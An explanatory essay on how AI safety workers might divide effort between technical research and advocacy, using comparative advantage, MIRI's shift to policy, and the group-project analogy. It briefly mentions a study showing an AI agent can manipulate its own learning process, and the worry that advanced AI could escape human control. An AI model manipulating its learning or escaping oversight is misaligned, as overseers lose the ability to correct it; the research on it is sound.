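# Who should do AI safety research and who should advocate: comparative advantage and the group-project analogy

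## What do researchers and advocates do, and why did the choice between them become contested?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field worry that AI systems more capable than any human could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They agree far more about the danger than about what to do. Some try to work out how to make such systems behave as intended. Others try to persuade governments, companies and the public to regulate the technology, slow it down or stop it. Few people do either kind of work, and time spent on one is not available for the other.

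Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, each person should take the task for which they give up the least other valuable work, even if they are better at another task. But people may choose for different reasons. An able pupil in a school group project often finds it easier to do the whole assignment alone than to get the others to do their share. According to the group-project analogy, a similar feeling may draw able people towards technical research and away from persuading strangers.

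### Three kinds of work

Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. A typical product is a paper. *2020 Updates and Strategy*, a yearly report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, lists one about machines that learn what people want while already acting. In it, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind showed how such a machine can manipulate its own learning process and identified the conditions under which it cannot.

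Governance researchers study which laws, policies and institutions would reduce AI risk. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a sample international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The agreement limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system and restricts some kinds of AI research. A companion post explains how the team chose the thresholds, which are counted in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs. Drafting such an agreement raises questions with partly technical answers, such as whether inspectors could monitor AI chips.

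Advocates try to change the decisions of governments, companies or the public through lobbying, campaigning, protest or public communication. The best-known recent example is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews drew millions of views.

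These kinds of work overlap, especially governance research and advocacy. The people who wrote the sample agreement also brief officials and, with the institute's chief executive and president, have held most of its meetings with policymakers. They also comment on bills. When Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the team called it "an exciting step", which is closer to an endorsement than an analysis. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, lists six papers for an academic workshop next to a clip of the chief executive on Fox News. Technical work can also serve as advocacy, as when a researcher uses engineering skills to build a demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour to persuade legislators.

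A workable way to tell research from advocacy is to ask what would count as failure. Armstrong's result would still be valid if no official ever heard of it, though an AI developer would have to use it before it did any good. A campaign fails if it changes no decisions, however sound its arguments.

### From solving the problem to slowing it down

The earliest organised work on AI risk was an attempt to solve the technical problem directly. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to get a very capable AI system to pursue goals that humans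 would accept.

Others who shared the worry started companies. Scott Alexander recounted this part of the history in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to start Anthropic as a more careful rival, and Alexander wrote that most of its early $580 million came from people in or near the safety movement. All three companies planned to build the technology properly before someone else built it badly.

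Alexander's title comes from his comparison of AI to an imagined "fossil fuel community" of oil companies and environmental campaigners, whose members all attend the same parties. Readers kept asking him why the safety movement did not fight the AI companies, and he gave two main reasons.

His first reason was the risk of handing the lead to someone else. Public shaming would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that cared less about safety would overtake them. Regulation could bind every American company but not China. He illustrated the choice with made-up dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. His second reason was that the movement could lose the cooperation it already had. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and most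 AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work. If the movement declared war on their field, those researchers might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

The first reason depends heavily on the made-up dates. Four extra years may not be worth ending up with a less careful developer, but Alexander allowed that the real dates might be 2030 and 2060, and thirty more years of alignment research could change the answer. He also told policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded really hard, but conceded the point when they asked whether it was harder than the technical alignment problem.

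Four months later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts discussed the neglected option at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She sketched the history of the field as a short conversation. Some people try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and give up after a decade and a half. Somebody then suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead. They reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but "we aren't delusional". Their reply expresses the group-project feeling on a very large scale. Grace complained that the field held political plans to a stricter standard of feasibility than technical ones.

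Despite her satire, Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, though she thought a sensible first guess was a strong "probably". She also warned that she saw only one corner of a large community, so her account of the neglect rests on what she had seen, not on a survey. But Alexander, who was arguing the other side, agreed that most people in AI safety were not trying to slow AI down.

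Within months the option was in the newspapers, and people who wanted to work against AI risk without doing research had campaigns to join. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. (A pause, in this debate, is any deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems.) The same month, Yudkowsky went further in *TIME*, demanding an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a campaign group that started in the Netherlands that spring, held its first protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels.

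### An institute changes its mind

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept publishing their reasons for changing course, which makes the change especially easy to follow. From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of idealised agents. In 2017 it began a second, more engineering-heavy programme and left most of that work unpublished. It was looking for a way to build AI without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment by which today's systems learn.

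In December 2020 Soares, then executive director, wrote that this programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Speed was also a factor, because MIRI saw the field as working to a deadline and thought research that moved too slowly should be abandoned, even if it might eventually have succeeded. The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing down why it was so pessimistic.

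In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI's goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

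Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. Hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time had fallen, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were better than some of the staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board, was nine years away. Over the same period, hope in persuasion had risen. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Both examples show public or political attention, but neither shows a government changing its decisions. Bourgon himself called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and ranked them first because every other plan he knew looked worse. This is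 a judgement about marginal value, the good that more work of one kind would do given how much people are already doing, so someone can accept it without believing that advocacy will probably succeed.

Not everyone at MIRI accepted it. In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, wrote that in the medium to long term research was "our greater comparative advantage". She wanted technical work that could support safety standards, and experimentally backed arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She thought such arguments were scarcer than appeals to the public, and she expected more from influencing the companies than from regulation in the next one to three years.

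On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, a commenter on MIRI's announcement also asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do work that needs quite different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would fail at politics while it succeeded "at dissuading people from doing technical research". A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the lack of progress on alignment was weak evidence that the problem could not be solved in time, because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches and many of them shared the same background assumptions. That objection has some force, given that Soares could not say in 2020 why his own programme had failed. It has less force against the deadline, because a new idea could arrive suddenly, as the commenter said, but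 nobody can count on it arriving in time.

Bourgon had written in January that policy and communications would "likely" come first. MIRI confirmed in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that they were the top priority. The following month, it set out a communications strategy whose objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The strategy was aimed mainly at policymakers, and secondarily at their advisers and the general public. MIRI also planned to say publicly what, by its account, many people in other organisations said only in private. Within advocacy, MIRI had to decide which work to leave to others. It chose not to organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, on the grounds that neither played to its strengths and that others were doing both.

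By December 2025, MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members. The 2026 budget set aside about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance, with a small amount of alignment work continuing. The same appeal described MIRI's work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, but that period also included early years of trying to speed AI up, and a stretch from about 2006 to 2012 when MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in risks from AI. The turn to advocacy was one of several changes of direction, but the first to make research a lower priority than persuading governments.

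It is hard to tell from MIRI's own reports whether the turn has worked. Members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Donors were slow to support the turn at first. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the initial total at $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Two large gifts, including $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, then more than made up the difference.

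### Two camps

The disagreement was in the open by October 2025, when Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, divided the community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", while Camp B does not want to race at all. People in Camp A typically believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of commercial pressure or because of China, and that their own company or country had better build it first. They tend to favour voluntary commitments, while people in Camp B tend to favour binding safety standards like those medicines must meet before they can be sold.

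Tegmark's evidence was two public statements. Members of both camps signed the first, on extinction, in 2023. In 2025 his side circulated the second, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it was safe and the public wanted it. He offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none of them signed. Whether someone signed separates the executives from the campaigners, but it is a less reliable guide to which camp other people belong to. One commenter, who wrote as a colleague to OpenAI employees, refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and because they thought a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark mentioned someone at a top company who agreed with the statement but kept quiet for fear of professional consequences.

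The labels still had an effect. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* there. This member concluded "with dismay" that Camp A had most of the money and influence in effective altruism, and no longer really identified with the movement. Others objected to sorting people into camps. A LessWrong reader worried that naming the groups would make the division between them more rigid, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply, called the framing counterproductive.

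Whether people support racing is also separate from whether they do research or advocacy. Someone who studies how to detect deception in AI models may want an immediate worldwide halt, and a lobbyist may work for a company that is racing. One commenter under Tegmark's post instead divided people by where they put their effort. In this version, some people think the race is nearly impossible to stop, so they work on making superintelligence safe, while others think safety is nearly impossible under race conditions, so they work on stopping the race. A third group is unsure and tries to see that both efforts get enough resources. Another commenter replied that almost nobody who claims the third position acts on it.

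Framed as a choice between research and advocacy, the disagreement is about what people should do with their working lives. One question is who should do which, given that people differ in what they are good at and in what they would otherwise be doing. Another is whether people now choose by estimating where their effort would do the most good, or because they feel that a hard problem is easier to solve alone than to explain to everyone else.

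## What does comparative advantage say about dividing the work?

Comparative advantage comes from the theory of trade. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo imagined that Portugal could make both cloth and wine with less labour than England. He argued that both countries would still gain if Portugal made the wine, England made the cloth and they traded. The reason is opportunity cost, which is how much of one thing a producer gives up to make another. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* applies the same reasoning to people. Someone who is slower than another worker at producing both apples and oranges will still give up less than that worker does to produce one of them.

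*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, an article from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the example of two people who must choose between research and outreach. In the same time, Carlie can produce 2 units of research or 7 of outreach, and Dave can produce 1 of research or 3 of outreach. Carlie has the absolute advantage in both because she can produce more of either. But she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up only 3, so Dave has the comparative advantage in research.

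Suppose the pair want one unit of research. If Carlie does it, it takes half her time, and together they also produce 6.5 units of outreach. If Dave does it, they produce 7. Because the amount of research is the same either way, they can compare the two options without deciding how much a unit of research is worth.

This assumes they want some research. If a unit of research is always worth the same as a unit of outreach, however much of each they already have, both should do outreach, for a total of 10. As 80,000 Hours explains, comparative advantage starts to matter when extra people in a role add less and less (diminishing returns), or when each kind of work makes the other more valuable (complementarity).

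### Not the thing one is best at

People often use "comparative advantage" to mean doing whatever they do best. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, described job candidates at the Centre for Effective Altruism who made this mistake. A candidate might be the best person in the world at tuning an employer's obscure database, and conclude that he should keep doing that and leave the charity's jobs to others. This reasoning ignores demand, because the world may need a middling graphic designer more than it needs a superb database tuner.

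Choosing the task at which one ranks highest among competitors is no better as a test. Tejas Subramaniam showed this in a comment on West's post by changing a textbook example about the basketball player LeBron James. Suppose James mows lawns faster than anyone alive, while other celebrities earn as much as he does from television commercials. He should still film the commercial, because he earns $30,000 for two hours of filming and the girl next door can mow the lawn.

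In AI safety, the same mistake would be to reason that someone good at mathematics should do technical research. In *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, Todd (2017), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned an audience of effective altruists about a version of this mistake. He suspected that many of them had concluded they should be researchers because they were analytical, though he gave no count. But if a community has plenty of analytical people and few who can do outreach, someone who is good at research by ordinary standards may still be more useful in outreach, because they are "relatively less bad" at it than their colleagues.

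### A rule for a whole group

With more than two people, the principle becomes a simple inequality. Let r be the research that a person would produce in a year and a the advocacy that the same person would produce instead. Let v be the marginal value of research (the good that one more unit would do) and w the marginal value of advocacy. The person adds r × v by researching and a × w by advocating. Research is the better choice when r × v is larger than a × w, or, after dividing both sides by a and v, when

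r/a > w/v.

Only the left side varies from person to person, so a group can rank its members by r/a, from highest to lowest. Everyone above a cut-off set by the marginal values does research, and everyone below it does advocacy.

In *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), Denise Melchin, writing as D_M_x, gave an example that uses both halves of the rule. Two people want to end factory farming. One has a biology degree and long experience as an activist, and the other has a history degree and a little experience as an activist. The biologist should normally research meat replacements and leave the activism to the historian, even though the biologist is the better activist. But if the world had more than enough good researchers and too few activists, the biologist should become an activist too, because the cut-off would have moved even though her abilities had not changed.

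The two halves are easy to confuse in an argument. MIRI's leaders were mostly judging the marginal values when they put policy work first, while Lisa Thiergart was talking about what the institute's staff could do well when she called research its greater comparative advantage. Both could have been right, because people with high ratios should still switch to advocacy if the cut-off is higher than their ratios.

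Four invented people show how much depends on the cut-off.

| Person | Research (r) | Advocacy (a) | r/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

How they should divide the work depends on how research and advocacy combine. In the simplest case, the group's total value is research plus advocacy. In the second, each kind of work has diminishing returns, which 80,000 Hours models by adding the square roots of the two totals. In the third, the two totals multiply, so either kind of work is useless without the other. The next table gives the total value in each case. Dev advocates throughout, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

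| How the totals combine | Only Ann researches | Ann and Ben research | Ann, Ben and Cat research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 + 9 = 19 | 16 + 5 = 21 | 19 + 2 = 21 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.16 | 6.24 | 5.77 |
| Product | 10 × 9 = 90 | 16 × 5 = 80 | 19 × 2 = 38 |

With a sum, Ann and Ben should research, Dev should advocate, and Cat may do either. With square roots, Cat should advocate and Ben should still research, though only by a small margin. With a product, Ben should advocate too. Although he is better at research than at advocacy, and a better researcher than Cat or Dev, the group loses 10 units if he does research.

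Ben's case also shows that the rule is exact only for small changes, and in a group of four a full-time job is a large one. Because output is a product, one more unit of research adds as much as the advocacy total, and one more unit of advocacy adds as much as the research total. When only Ann researches, the cut-off is therefore 10/9, or about 1.1. Ben's ratio of 1.5 is above that, which favours research, but moving him there changes the totals to 16 and 5 and raises the cut-off to 3.2, well above his ratio. Anyone choosing between two whole jobs in a small group therefore has to compare the product under each option. (If Ben could divide his time without becoming worse at either task, he should spend about 29 per cent of it on research, which would raise the product to 92.) In a field of thousands, one person barely moves the cut-off, so the rule works without this comparison.

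When each role has room for exactly one person, Ricardo's measure of comparative advantage can favor the less productive assignment. In the opening version of the Carlie and Dave example, which has this limit, Dave scores 4 in outreach instead of 3. He gives up 4 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Carlie gives up 3.5, so by Ricardo's measure Carlie should be the researcher. But if their outputs are added together, the pair do better with Dave in research (7 + 1 = 8) than with Carlie there (2 + 4 = 6), because Carlie loses 5 units by leaving outreach and Dave loses 3. If the outputs are multiplied instead, Ricardo's measure gives the better assignment, since 2 × 4 is more than 7 × 1. 80,000 Hours avoids the conflict by defining comparative advantage more broadly than Ricardo did, as the job where a person has the most impact once people coordinate.

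Sometimes a group should not divide the work at all. If people become more productive as others join them in the same task, the group may do best when everyone takes the same role. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Carlie and Dave produce 100 units if they both do outreach but only 50 if they specialise.

### Do research and advocacy add up or multiply?

So Ben's career depends on which row of the table describes AI safety. In 2025 a writer from the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, argued for the product. The writer proposed that the expected value of AI governance work is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. Companies that expect to lose from a rule will fight it, and the staff who advise politicians have almost no time to study any one proposal. If P is close to zero, even excellent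 policy ideas change almost nothing.

The same writer thought technical ideas were different because computer scientists and their managers already want AI systems that follow instructions reliably. Someone who discovers an affordable way to make a system safer may have to promote it a little at conferences, but the idea should mostly spread by itself. On this account, missing knowledge holds back technical safety, while bad incentives hold back governance.

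If that is right, technical research should be added to advocacy, and governance research should be multiplied by it. Ben is a good researcher, but whether he should do research or advocate also depends on his subject. He should do research if he works on detecting deception in AI models, and advocate if his research is about licensing laws.

The claim about technical ideas depends heavily on their being "affordable". A technique that makes a model both safer and more useful needs no lobbying. If a technique delays a release by six months or makes a model much more expensive to run, a company may leave it to its rivals, and the writer expected companies in a race to skimp on such things. The value of the technique then depends on whether a law or public pressure makes companies adopt it, so research and advocacy again multiply each other's value. Technical research probably contains both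 kinds of idea, and nobody has measured the proportions.

The product form has a weakness too, because it counts only new research. Taken literally, it implies that a year without new policy research would be worthless, however many advocates were at work. But advocates can also use older research, and the writer from the Center for AI Policy feared a glut of "orphaned" ideas that experts had worked out but no politician had taken up. Suppose the four people inherit 20 units of such research. If Ann adds 10 more while the others advocate, the total is 30 × 9 = 270. If all four advocate, it is 20 × 14 = 280. So Ann should now advocate too, even though she is twice as good at research.

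If they instead start with 20 units of existing advocacy and no stock of research, the answer reverses, and Ann, Ben and Cat should all do research, for a product of 19 × 22 = 418. Under the product form, then, the fact that advocacy is essential does not imply that more people should advocate. Research is essential too, and the next person should do whichever kind of work is scarcer. Counting staff, money and unused ideas shows which one that is.

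### Where the theory strains

The example uses exact numbers, but real research and advocacy have no common unit. This matters less than it seems to. If we count advocacy in units half as large, every a doubles and every ratio halves, so the order of the people stays the same. The best division of labour also stays the same if we multiply research by advocacy, but it can change if we add them, because adding assumes that a unit of one is worth a unit of the other. For example, if a unit of advocacy is actually worth 1.8 units of research, only Ann should research.

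To calculate the ratios, someone also has to judge that Ann produces ten times as much research as Dev, and this problem is harder to avoid. Output is hard to compare when one researcher might prove a theorem about idealised agents while another builds a tool for inspecting a model, or when one advocate might brief a senator while another organises a march. Large differences between people may be obvious, but nobody can measure finely enough to apply a cut-off of 1.1 or 1.5. People also disagree about the marginal values for reasons of principle. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe in time will put the value of technical research near zero, which puts almost everyone on the advocacy side of the cut-off.

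Skills also grow with practice, so the ratios are partly a result of earlier choices. Christiano (2013), in draft notes on whether to work directly on a cause or earn money for it, counted the skills, knowledge and connections that come from direct work among its main benefits. Someone who starts with equal talent for research and advocacy may have a ratio of 3 after five years in a laboratory, or a third after five years in a parliament. For a student, a small difference now is weak evidence about which work to choose, and the skill the field will lack later matters more. The effect of practice also counts against having Ben split his week, since he would learn both skills more slowly.

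One reader of the D_M_x post described how responding to today's shortage can go wrong. A capable researcher takes an operations job because the community is short of operations staff, then finds it hard to return to research by the time someone better at operations joins. Another reader argued instead that people with broad skills should stay flexible and fill whichever gap is open, because nobody can predict shortages well and the community had declared a new one every year or so. The better course probably depends on how long the training takes. Someone can learn to organise an event in months, while a doctorate or a network of contacts in government takes years.

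The ratio rule fails when someone's work does harm. Suppose Dev is a clumsy campaigner who makes officials less willing to listen, so that his advocacy is worth −2 instead of 2. His ratio is now 1 divided by −2, the lowest in the group, so the rule would send him into advocacy. This is wrong because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The original comparison of r × v with a × w still gives the right answer. In the product form, Dev's campaigning would cut the group's total from 70, if he did nothing, to 50, while a year of his research would raise it to 77. Harm can also come from the policy itself, since strong advocacy for a bad policy does more damage than weak advocacy for it.

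Scott Alexander feared that an anti-industry campaign would have negative output by turning AI researchers against safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* suggests why negative output may be common. Everyone in a community shares its reputation, so one person's blunder harms all the others. And when each person acts on their own judgement, the least cautious member decides for everyone. The article borrows an example from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas, in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to follow the median view of their colleagues before doing anything risky. This advice is sensible for a dangerous virus but less clearly so for a protest or a blunt interview, because a community made up mostly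 of researchers may be a poor judge of campaigning.

In the example, somebody looks at the table and tells Ben what to do, but nobody assigns work across the whole field. In ordinary trade, prices guide much of the division of work, since a country earns more by exporting what it can make at a low opportunity cost. Charities and campaigns have no price that reflects how much good a worker does, so 80,000 Hours concluded that comparative advantage matters only to the extent that people respond to one another's choices. They have to know what others are doing, be willing to change their plans and roughly agree about what is valuable. The two camps that Max Tegmark described do not agree about what is valuable, and a campaigner who thinks laboratory research helps the race will not fill a gap in that research.

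When someone won't adjust to what others do, the best job for everyone else changes. Suppose, in the product case, that Ann insists on advocating. If Ben, Cat and Dev follow the ideal plan and also advocate, the group produces no research and so no value. Their best response is for Ben and Cat to research while Dev advocates, which yields a value of 9 × 7 = 63.

Small groups have managed to coordinate by talking. When 80,000 Hours was new, Todd and a colleague called Matt could each have run it or taken a well-paid job to fund it. Matt could earn much more, and Todd seemed better suited to running the organisation, so Todd ran it and Matt became one of its largest early donors. In larger groups, the consequences of each person's choice become hard to follow. In 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*, Todd recalled candidates who turned down a research job there because they assumed that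 someone equally good would take it. Robert Wiblin, who was better, took the job, but he had to leave his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A man from a third organisation gave half his time to replacing him, and that organisation then had to look for a new director.

West thought that cases as simple as Todd and Matt's were rare, and that the theory misled people more often than it helped them, because job seekers seldom know who else is available. Christiano had suggested a way to decide with less information. Suppose a person could create value V by working on a project, or earn a salary S elsewhere and use it to hire others. If each person hired creates V′ and would otherwise earn S′, the salary pays for S/S′ of them. Earning is better when V′/S′ is greater than V/S. This is the same ratio rule, and the cut-off is the ratio V′/S′ for the person who would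 take the job if the pay were slightly higher.

The same shortcut works for research and advocacy. People can compare themselves with someone who is wavering between the two instead of estimating the marginal values. If Ben is wavering, people with clearly higher ratios than his should research and people with clearly lower ones should advocate. This assumes that the present division of labour is roughly correct. In a field with far too many researchers, someone who is wavering is the wrong person to use for the comparison.

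The last strain may matter most for the choice between research and advocacy. All these calculations divide up a fixed group, but the pool of possible advocates is much larger than the AI safety community. D_M_x noted that the community is the wrong comparison group when outsiders can fill a role, and gave the example of development economists at the United Nations, of whom the world already has a decent number. Few outsiders can do technical alignment research without years of training, but many already know how to lobby a legislature, run a press office or organise a campaign, and hiring them takes no one away from research.

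Eve, a professional campaigner who produces 8 units of advocacy and no research, is one such person. If she joins the group in the product case, it gets 10 × 17 = 170 when only Ann researches and 16 × 13 = 208 when Ann and Ben both do. So Ben should go back to research, even if Eve produces only 2 units of advocacy. Showing that the field needs more advocacy is therefore not enough to show that its researchers should become advocates.

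But Eve has to care about the problem, or at least work well on it without caring. Christiano thought it was hard to pay people to do something they don't value for its own sake, because people who do value it work harder and more creatively in ways an employer can't monitor. Someone also has to find Eve, explain the danger to her and raise money for her salary, and the arithmetic doesn't include that effort.

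## Is it easier to solve the problem alone than to get others to help?

Many able people suspect that recruiting someone like Eve would take more effort than she would save them. People who have done most of the work on a school group project will recognise this suspicion. The comparison with AI safety comes from *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation that LessWrong user jacobjacob published in October 2023. Elmore was organising protests for a pause in AI development, and Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Both had recently attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, and jacobjacob was trying to decide what to think of such protests.

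Miles had come to think that a pause would be better than none, but he was much less sure that campaigning for one would help. A technical problem may be complicated, he said, but someone can sit down and analyse it. In advocacy it is hard "to even know the sign of anything", meaning whether an action does good or harm. Political actions often have the opposite of their intended effect, and people who think they understand politics get few chances to test their theories. He felt almost dishonest loudly advocating a policy when he saw at least a 20 per cent chance that it would make things worse.

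The group-project analogy came a little later, apparently also from Miles, who said that doing the whole assignment alone often seems a lot easier than trying to "somehow wrangle everybody in this group" into working together.

The participants began to doubt the comparison almost immediately. One pointed out that a group project is meant to teach pupils to work in a group, so a pupil who does it alone misses much of the education. A more damaging objection was that the technical problems in group projects are "artificially easy". A teacher picks a problem that the class can solve in the time available, but nobody picked the alignment problem that way. Pupils who conclude from group projects that the technical half is the easy half are therefore generalizing from problems chosen because they were soluble.

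School also distorts how hard it is to get others to help, though it's unclear whether it makes this look easier or harder than it is in AI safety. An able pupil can't choose, pay or dismiss her classmates, so organising them is harder than most management jobs. But no classmate loses money when the group finishes its report, whereas an advocate of AI regulation has to overcome companies that expect to lose a lot. School experience is therefore poor evidence about whether AI safety research or advocacy is harder.

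Elmore's intuitions came from a different education. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, according to *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an Inside View interview from the same period. She told Miles that in biology a procedure can fail the same way 60 times and then suddenly work. She expected technical problems outside the classroom to be solvable but really hard.

A reader of the dialogue objected that people learn from history how hard politics is, and gave Covid as an example. In his reply (also in *All of Robert Miles's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong), Miles agreed that humanity had done superbly on the technical problem of Covid but had still failed, in his view because of politics. He wanted more than one example before drawing a lesson. Covid supports the intuition that politics is harder, but it is a bad reason to avoid working on politics, since the technical success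 did not make up for the political failure.

Miles was partly describing distaste. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room and political argument to mud wrestling, and he worried that people who phrase things to persuade others end up believing the distorted version. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and said Miles's attitude hurt her feelings because she cared about accuracy too. Miles may be right that advocacy endangers clear thinking, which would be a real drawback, but that has no bearing on whether advocacy works.

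Elmore's own experience on that point was mixed. The Meta protesters demanded that the company not share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. She thought this message was simple and was astonished by how much confusion there was. But earlier that year she had cried with relief when polls showed that most people favoured a pause, because it meant that the safety community did not have to find a solution alone. By the end of the conversation Miles still did not want to do advocacy himself but wanted somebody to do it, which is how many pupils feel about organising a group project.

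### When working alone is right

Suppose a report would take an able pupil 20 hours alone. Three classmates can each work at half her speed, but she needs 6 hours to find them, explain the assignment and divide it up. Together the four work at 2.5 times her speed and finish in another 8 hours, for a total of 14. If only two classmates help, the total is 16 hours. With one it is 19.3 hours, and if nobody helps it is 26. Her decision therefore depends on how many classmates she expects to say yes, and psychologists have run experiments on how well people predict this.

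Working alone makes more sense for smaller jobs. Three helpers save her 60 per cent of her working time, which exceeds the 6 hours she spends recruiting them only if the job would have taken her more than 10 hours alone. On the 20-hour report, she saves no time overall if she has to spend another 6 hours correcting her classmates' mistakes. If their time matters as much as hers, the group is wasteful even when it goes well, because its members spend 38 hours in total on a report she could have written in 20.

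An able pupil who prefers to write a school report alone is often right to do so. But if a job needs 2,000 hours of her work and is due in 100 hours, she can finish only a twentieth of it alone. MIRI's leaders thought they were in roughly this position when they lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time.

Recruiting classmates one by one would also take too long. At 2 hours each, her best option is to recruit about 43, and the job still takes 175 hours. She could recruit people faster, for instance by spending 10 hours on a speech to the whole school. If 50 people join after the speech, they finish in 87 hours. Or she could ask the teacher for more time. With 200 hours instead of 100, the 43 classmates would be enough.

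In AI safety, calling for a pause is like asking for more time on a group project. Unskilled classmates can help most with this request, because they can sign it even if they can't write a page of the report.

These calculations assume that any number of people can share the hours, which is doubtful for research. If one person has to do 150 of the 2,000 hours in sequence, no number of helpers can meet a 100-hour deadline, and the only option is to extend it. Nobody knows how many hours the alignment problem needs or how many of them researchers can share. Someone who thinks it needs 2,000 hours, rather than 20, has good reason to start talking to people instead of getting on with the research.

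### Best shots and weakest links

The arithmetic treats AI safety as one job that somebody has to finish. Some problems have a different structure, and in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave names to two of them. Economists had usually assumed that a shared benefit depends on the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer considered what happens when it depends on the largest contribution or the smallest. If the contributions are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the three cases are:

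- sum: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best shot: the largest of the x's
- weakest link: the smallest of the x's.

A cure for a disease is a best-shot good, because only one team has to find it for everyone to be able to use it. Jack Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good was flood protection on an island where each inhabitant builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest stretch of dyke determines how safe the whole island is.

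A school report is a best-shot good. The group hands in one report and everyone gets the same mark, even if three of the four did nothing, so one member can do the whole project alone. On the island, an inhabitant who doesn't want to work with his neighbours can't protect himself by building his own dyke twice as high. Once his section is higher than the lowest one, raising it further is useless, and he would do better to work on his neighbour's section or persuade the neighbour to start digging.

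An alignment method protects people only if the developers of dangerous systems adopt it, and they may not if it is costly. Technical safety research is therefore not purely a best-shot good, even though one group could discover a method and publish it for everyone. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous system, a perfect method exists, and each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of using it. The chance that all five use it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten companies, it is 35 per cent. Improving the method's safety cannot raise these figures, but an advocate or regulator who raised each company's chance to 98 per cent would raise the chance that all five use it to 90 per cent.

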